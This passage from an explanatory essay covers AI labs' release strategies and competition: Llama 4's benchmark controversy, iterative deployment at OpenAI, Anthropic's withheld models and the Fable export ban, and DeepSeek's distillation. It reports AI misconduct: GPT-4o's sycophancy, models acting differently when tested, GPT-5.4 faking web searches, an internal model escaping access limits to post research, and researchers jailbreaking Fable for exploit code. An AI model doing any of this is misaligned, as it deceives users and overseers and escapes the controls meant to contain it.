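But the public couldn't download that version. Meta disclosed in small print that it had tuned the experimental model for conversation, and the model tended to give long, chatty replies full of emoji. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released, it came in 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not met its expectations for companies, and changed its rules. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test questions.

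Researchers later found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on LMArena before the launch. Testing that many versions can inflate a score even if none is better than the others, because each score contains some random error. The highest score among 27 equally good models will on average be about two standard errors above their true level. Meta was iterating quickly, but it may have learned more from the votes about pleasing voters than about building a better model.

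Haste probably made matters worse. Meta said it had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that other companies would need several days to get them working properly. Many people therefore first tried Llama 4 in a faulty form. But Meta had reportedly postponed the launch at least twice because the models were disappointing, so rushing doesn't explain why they were weak.

Meta delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale AI's chief executive to run a new AI laboratory. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different tests.

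At the end of May 2026, only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had at least 5 percent of the market for AI assistant apps. Meta had more money than OpenAI and billions of existing users, but it didn't have a leading chatbot app. App market share understates Meta's reach, however, because many people use its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram.

### Who was ahead in late 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI led in users, while Anthropic led it in revenue:

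| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 1.2 billion a week (November) | 1 billion a month (August) | No comparable figure |
| Share of web visits to AI chatbots, October | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Share of the AI assistant app market, end of May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Revenue, July to September | About $10 billion | No separate figure | About $17 billion |

The user figures make Google look closer to OpenAI than it is, because a person who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user. The web figures make Google look further behind than it is. As 林 points out, they leave out mobile apps, and Google gets a lot of its use from Android phones. They also leave out AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature in Google's search engine that has more than a billion monthly users.

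ChatGPT's audience is still growing. It gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to figures from OpenAI's consumer product lead in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). But Palazzolo and Woo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that it approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned. ChatGPT's rivals have grown faster. Gemini and Claude's combined share of web visits rose by about 20 percentage points between October 2025 and October 2026.

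OpenAI has had more trouble making money from its users. In December 2026 it announced that more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, or about one for every twelve weekly users. Advertising brings in only about 6 percent of its revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). At the end of November, OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target, according to a report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

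OpenAI also lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its early launch has not yet produced a profit.

Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among business customers, although it released its first chatbot months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's business sales are growing too, and the company told Forlini that their annual rate had doubled in the third quarter. A business can compare several models on its own work and use different ones for different tasks, so it has less reason than a casual user to stay with the first product it tried.

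No company has a clear lead in capability. Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026. One praised its ability to operate a computer but recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Google's newest model, Neon, has been popular since late November. Altman said GPT-6.2 was very smart but admitted that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make it easier to use. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI took a model that was hardly more capable than its predecessors and made it much easier to use.

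### How much launching first mattered

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta had released a similar public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022, and Character.AI had opened its own service in September, but neither became as popular. In Golder and Tellis's terms, OpenAI was an early leader rather than a pioneer. Early leaders kept their lead far more often than pioneers did, so ChatGPT's four-year lead is not very surprising.

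Product design explains ChatGPT's initial success better than timing does, since similar models had been available to developers for almost a year without attracting nearly as much attention. But timing helped OpenAI keep its users. By the time Google had a better model, hundreds of millions of people were already used to ChatGPT, and many had no strong reason to switch.

Google's distribution let it survive its late start. It can put Gemini in front of people through Search, Android phones and the Chrome browser, without persuading them to download anything. Distribution wasn't enough by itself, since Google had the same advantage throughout Bard's disappointing first year. Gemini grew fastest after its models improved. Meta's experience also suggests that a company needs a good model before distribution helps much.

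Billions of dollars from Microsoft paid for much of the computing power behind OpenAI's models, and Google's advertising profits let it spend years catching up. Google also designs its own AI chips, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia, the main supplier to the rest of the industry. OpenAI still has to raise money from investors, and it expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. A startup with a chatbot as unpopular as Google's was in 2023, and no other income, might not have lasted until 2025.

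Launching early was probably decisive for OpenAI's lead in users, but not for its revenue, business customers or the quality of its models. Google would probably have more chatbot users today if it had released LaMDA in 2021. But it might also have had its embarrassing failures sooner, when its model was weaker and no rival was making similar mistakes.

Despite the delay, Google has kept the search business it was trying to protect. OpenAI says people now ask ChatGPT about a fifth as many search-like questions as they ask Google. That is a large share for a four-year-old product, but Google still handles most searches, and it now answers many of them with its own AI.

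## Releasing in order to learn: from GPT-2 to the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has long argued that releasing a model early can make AI safer as well as win customers. It makes the case for this policy, called iterative deployment, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. On that view, earlier models were useful mainly for practice, and it made sense to handle them with more care than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing each system also gives people time to adapt.

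This works only if the early failures are small and the next model is similar enough to the last one for the lessons to apply. OpenAI concedes that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version, the one with the fewest parameters, or weights. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or produce abusive posts automatically. OpenAI could not recall a version once its weights were public. It published the larger versions over nine months, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

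| Release in 2019 | Parameters | How credible readers found its news stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University collected the scores. The last doubling in model size made the stories only slightly more convincing, so OpenAI became more willing to publish the largest model.

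The findings on detection were less encouraging. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the largest model's writing about 95 percent of the time. If one in every 100 posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector were right 95 percent of the time about both human and machine writing, then out of 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

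OpenAI also watched online forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but little sign that they were able to. This is weak evidence because, as Solaiman and colleagues admit, governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe. It also can't show whether the delay prevented misuse or whether there was little to prevent.

The delay became less useful as others caught up. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version five times as large. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI finished its staged release to give the field a complete example.

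EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks and that withholding the model kept independent researchers from studying those risks. OpenAI partly met this objection by giving four research institutions access to the larger versions.

A staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before it published the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

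### Keeping control of GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let approved customers use the model through its API. It reviewed each application before launch and could cut off anyone who misused the model. OpenAI (2020) said this would make misuse easier to stop and would help pay for research. Safety and revenue both favored the API, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more to the company.

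GPT-3 provides the best evidence that developers learn unexpected things from use. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 in many other ways, including to advertise dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI had also limited how much text GPT-3 could write at once because it worried about long fake articles. A trial with a few customers showed that the limit had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

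OpenAI held GPT-4 back for longer, finishing training in August 2022 and releasing the model in March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had tested it for faults. Meanwhile, it used lessons from ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model, to improve GPT-4. By OpenAI's own measures, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. This was a sensible combination of speed and caution, because OpenAI could learn from public use of a weaker model while experts tested GPT-4.

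But OpenAI's partner Microsoft had put GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot a month before OpenAI's own release. Despite OpenAI's months of testing, within days the chatbot had insulted users in long conversations and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five questions.

### The update that flattered people

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote some, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

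OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. This change and several others had each looked good separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

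The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catch the mistake because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It tracked thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between two replies, and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Running the same trial for another month might only have made the company more confident.

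Correcting the mistake was much faster. The update reached everyone on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, so the whole episode lasted around five days. OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the old version. It also helped that the fault was obvious in ordinary conversations and that, as OpenAI noted, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

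OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small changes. It had not announced the update it rolled back in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

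### What the rollback could not undo

Restoring the old model did not help people who had already acted on the new one's encouragement, and nobody knows how many had. OpenAI said it learned from the episode that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had not been a main focus of its safety work.

Some of the harm attributed to ChatGPT had nothing to do with the update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits, four of them over suicides, followed in November and alleged that the company had released GPT-4o too soon. These are allegations, and it is hard to establish what a chatbot contributed to a death. But if they are true, GPT-4o itself was dangerous,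 and going back to an earlier version would not have made it safe.

News reports also linked ChatGPT to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Around the same time, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, according to Gizmodo. Microsoft had noticed a similar problem with Bing more than two years earlier. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that in October 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations to a different model, GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI had corrected a fault that annoyed millions of people within days, but it took much longer to deal with one that mostly affected people in distress. These people may be less likely to complain, and when they give a response a thumbs-up, that can be a sign of the problem.

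### Rivals, bystanders and the burden of proof

Each release can also push other companies to hurry. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and ChatGPT's launch later prompted Google to declare a "code red". Even a partial release shows rivals what can be done. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argues that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved, and OpenAI had done that with GPT-2 before it published the full model. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

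OpenAI has replied that competition can reward safety. Its researchers developed InstructGPT to study how to make models follow people's intentions, and customers greatly preferred it to the original GPT-3. The company admits that safety and competitiveness will sometimes conflict, since more powerful models often take longer to check. The GPT-4o update is an example, because users in the trial seemed to like the version that was worse for them.

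Caution can spread too. After OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. But developers had far less money to lose by waiting then than they do now.

Another objection is that users cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. Someone who receives AI-written spam, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's learning process. OpenAI has acknowledged that a product can be useful to its customers but bad for society, such as automated advertising copy. Starting with a small group of approved users limits how many other people can be harmed, but doesn't give those people a say. In the GPT-4o case, even the users did not know they were trying something new.

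By 2025, OpenAI was attributing its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former employee who helped write both the GPT-2 report and the 2022 account of misuse, accused the company of rewriting history and of leaning toward release unless someone could prove an immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The GPT-2 record largely supports him. OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment in 2019, when it published a small model, studied what happened and used the results to decide on the next one. It took longer between steps than it did later, and it put more of the burden of proof on the case for release.

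### Learning before the public does

Testing before release also has a weakness, because models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations.

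Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried a more realistic method. They took real conversations with an older model, without the users' names, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies and compared their rate with the rate after release. When the true rate of a fault had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses. These figures cover only types of forbidden content, the one area where both methods apply.

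The method is better at predicting large changes than at estimating exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. In the worst case, it predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The real figure was 35.2. Rare disasters are even harder to predict, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

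Replaying conversations requires an earlier release, so it is partly a product of iterative deployment. But it also weakens the case for testing on the public, because a company can learn from its last release before exposing anyone to the next.

Neither replays nor customers can help if a model does harm during training or while only company staff are using it. In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work by itself for long periods. The model got around restrictions on its access to the outside world and posted research results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI took the post down quickly but could not reverse the leak, because other researchers had already copied the method. The leak was harmless, and even useful to those researchers.

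OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time, then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this as support for iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. The episode supports starting with a few closely watched users, but it is weaker support for releasing models to the public, since OpenAI found these faults without doing so. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that even an unreleased model can harm outsiders.

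OpenAI's rules had mostly concerned release. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, and only one that reached the more dangerous "Critical" level needed them during development. The company still wants to learn from use, but in September 2026 it went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

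Outsiders have few ways to see whether this is happening. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. In November the company let in staff from four organizations, but the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Hundreds of millions of users could report problems with the flattering GPT-4o, but only people OpenAI lets in can do that for an unreleased model.

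## Claude: releases delayed, restricted and withdrawn

OpenAI has mostly released its models and learned from what users found. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, has twice kept a finished model from the public, and in June 2026 the US government made it withdraw two more. Even so, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI by the third quarter of 2026. The timing of Anthropic's growth gives little support to the idea that caution caused it.

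### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company used the model for safety research and began offering it to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It released Claude in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and in the same month as GPT-4.

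Amodei has since said he feared that releasing Claude would push other companies to launch models without proper safety checks, NDTV reported. Anthropic was already writing in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating new ones, so the explanation isn't a recent attempt to recast the decision as a sacrifice.

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* put the likely cost in the billions of dollars. That estimate is plausible, since ChatGPT still had about five times Claude's share of web visits in October 2026, but it assumes Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. BlenderBot and Character.AI reached the public before ChatGPT without becoming nearly as popular, and a 50-person startup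 would have struggled to serve millions of users in a week. Amodei also told Fortune that the founders had no idea how the company would make money when they started it.

The delay also achieved less than Anthropic had hoped. If Claude had started the race in the summer of 2022, it would have begun only a few months earlier than it did. Anthropic could use those months for research, but Amodei's argument against slowing down in 2023 was that the models were still too weak to teach researchers much, and that applies even more strongly to 2022. He told Perrigo that holding Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

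Amodei compares the choice of whether to release a model to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards whoever takes the risk. Anthropic cooperated by delaying Claude, but OpenAI was already worried that a rival would release a chatbot first and did not wait. Anthropic kept its delay private, so it could hardly have persuaded OpenAI to wait too.

### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

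Four years later, Anthropic had a more specific reason to wait, because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar one.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

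| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's strongest models |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Glasswing partners get Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5; some Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Nobody outside Anthropic, after a government order |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access |

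The model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had patched both by the time Anthropic described them.

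Most of the other flaws seem to have gone unfixed for much longer. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger may omit some repairs, but most of the flaws would still be unfixed unless it omitted thousands.

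As in Landolt and colleagues' model, defenders still have work to do after finding a flaw, and Mythos sped up the search far more than that later work. A head start therefore helps only to the extent that defenders can fix flaws before it ends. Anthropic's spending also favored the search, with only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups compared with the $100 million in credits, although partners could use the credits for repairs too.

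Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable passes high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. Its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that greater confidence in them was very much the reason the company released Fable when it did.

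It is harder to say when rivals caught up. In late June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that officials saw similar dangers in it. Around July 1 a Chinese model matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back*. These signs are rough, since a test score doesn't show that a model can chain several flaws into one attack as Mythos can, but they suggest that defenders had a head start of around three months.

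Anthropic suffered no visible commercial harm from keeping its best model from the public. Its revenue grew by 144 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Fable 5 was on sale for only about three of the second quarter's 91 days.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable or Mythos, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone.

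The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. If so, the order removed very little danger. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and David Sacks, speaking for the administration's side, accused the company of having "refused to fix" the problem.

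Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he tied that power to assessments by qualified outsiders and to protections against political favoritism. The June order came by letter and took effect immediately.

Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported, and Fable returned the next day. The best estimate of what the absence cost comes from FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which compares forecasts from before and during the ban:

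| Forecast | Before the ban | During the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate of revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a stock-market listing by late May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Low-end value 90 days after listing | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The main forecast did not change, but the bad outcomes became worse and more likely. After the ban ended, the low-end value recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgments, not measured losses, but later events fit them fairly well. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the forecast made during the ban.

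The damage was small partly because Anthropic had plenty else to sell. Claude Code, its coding tool and fastest-growing product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not cover. Fable had also been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. OpenAI could not take full advantage because the government was also holding back GPT-5.6 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

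The ban therefore tested whether a company could survive losing its newest model for a few weeks while its main rival was under a similar restriction. A company with a good range of older models evidently can. In 2022 Anthropic had no older models on the market, so holding Claude back left it without a product while a rival was free to launch.

Some of the harm outlasted the ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about this and about worse performance. Customers had also learned that the government could switch off an American model overnight. While the ban was in force, Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that foreign customers might drift toward suppliers in their own countries. Anthropic's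 total revenue shows no sign of this, though a slow drift would be hard to see in a company growing this fast.

### Did caution pay?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Customers who had been with the company for a year were spending about nine times as much as before. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

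Anthropic's founders predicted something like this. Jack Clark, its policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's bet was to "show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Its reputation for being safer may well have reassured some large companies. But nobody has measured how many customers chose Claude for that reason, and there are more ordinary explanations for the company's growth.

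The most obvious reason is that Claude is good at writing code, which businesses will pay a lot for. FutureSearch expected Claude Code alone to bring in $21 billion a year by May 2027, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's total revenue. Makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor, also buy access to Claude. Anthropic's late start with the public mattered less in this market because businesses switch models more readily than casual users do.

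The third quarter is a rough test of these explanations. Fable was available throughout, yet growth slowed to 47 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of the models in practice. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal dip and problems with how Anthropic retains data from Fable. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by another $600 million. Anthropic had not become less careful meanwhile, so its sales seem to have followed the quality of its models more closely than its caution.

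Growth also depended on getting enough computing power. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and made an operating loss of $567 million. Without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. By early November its existing and new spending commitments totaled about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A more cautious company with less money could have had the same models but been unable to serve the customers who wanted them.

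Restraint has cost Anthropic some business. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and courts have so far disagreed about whether it had the authority to do so, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company told investors it might suffer "material revenue losses" as a result. Companies list every danger they can think of in documents for investors, however, and Anthropic could afford the loss because its revenue has more than doubled since.

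Holding models back did not stop Anthropic from becoming one of the most successful companies in the industry, but it probably wasn't the reason for that success.

### The race to the top

Anthropic builds AI despite being very worried about it. *Core views on AI safety* explains this partly by arguing that some dangers appear only in the strongest models and some safety methods work only on large ones. A lab that fell far behind could not study either.

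The other part is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, and it competes for staff who care about safety. When someone joins because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He does not use the phrase to mean that Anthropic should hurry to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

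The idea has had some success. Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. But Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that such voluntary commitments could easily give way to the profit motive. Anthropic loosened its own policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan said it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported.

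A more serious objection is that a careful leader still speeds up everyone else. Amodei accepts this, writing that the strategy works best from the front but that being in front "also accelerates the field". In 2023 Anthropic said it had waited to release Claude until others had nearly caught up. A year later it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable publicly available model. Even a private model can speed up rivals, because they learn what is possible, much as they did from GPT-2.

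Whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall depends on what its rivals would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The practices that spread most readily required fairly little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety policy. Giving up a launch did not spread in the same way. OpenAI released ChatGPT within months of Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back, and restricted GPT-5.6 in 2026 because the government asked it to. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will slow the growth of its models' capabilities only if the rest of the industry does too, so it apparently doesn't expect rivals to follow its example when the sacrifice is that large.

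## How long a lead in AI lasts: DeepSeek and automated research

OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar one about four months later. Such copying shortens a lead. A lead might last longer if AI helps to build its successor, since the developer with the best model would also have the best research assistant. Researchers can measure copying fairly well by comparing public models, but they know much less about the effect of automated research because most of the evidence is inside the labs.

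### How DeepSeek followed o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Most chatbots at the time answered immediately, and the extra reasoning made o1 much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model work longer on each question would help. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the release confirmed this, so rivals could put their effort into an approach they knew would work.

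DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. To build it, DeepSeek took V3, a general model it had finished a month earlier, and trained it on problems whose answers a computer could check. Rewarding correct answers taught the model to reason at greater length and to go back over its mistakes. DeepSeek published the method and the model's weights, so the next followers had much more to work from than DeepSeek had got from OpenAI.

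DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It later said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the V3 figure left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware. The $5.6 million is therefore roughly what the final training run costs a company that already has the chips, the staff and a working design.

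R1 also wasn't as useful as o1, even though it matched o1 on tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration. They judged, however, that by August 2026 the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

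### What followers can copy

Some knowledge spreads because its owners publish it, as Google did with the transformer. Knowledge also flows both ways between China and the United States. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train versions of Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

In distillation, a follower sends a leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets worked solutions that the leader's model could write only after expensive training. Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because the follower's model mostly learns what the leader's can already do.

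Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They also mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly called itself ChatGPT. That is weaker evidence, because a model could learn to do this from the many ChatGPT outputs on the web.

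A lab can close suspicious accounts, but its customers still see the model's answers and can distill it by training another model on them. Keeping a model private prevents this, which gives labs a commercial reason to hold back their best models.

Leads last longer when they depend on factories and practical skill. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and that the makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines have kept theirs as well. AI companies depend on the chips these machines produce, but their training methods are much easier to pass on.

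### How far behind the followers are

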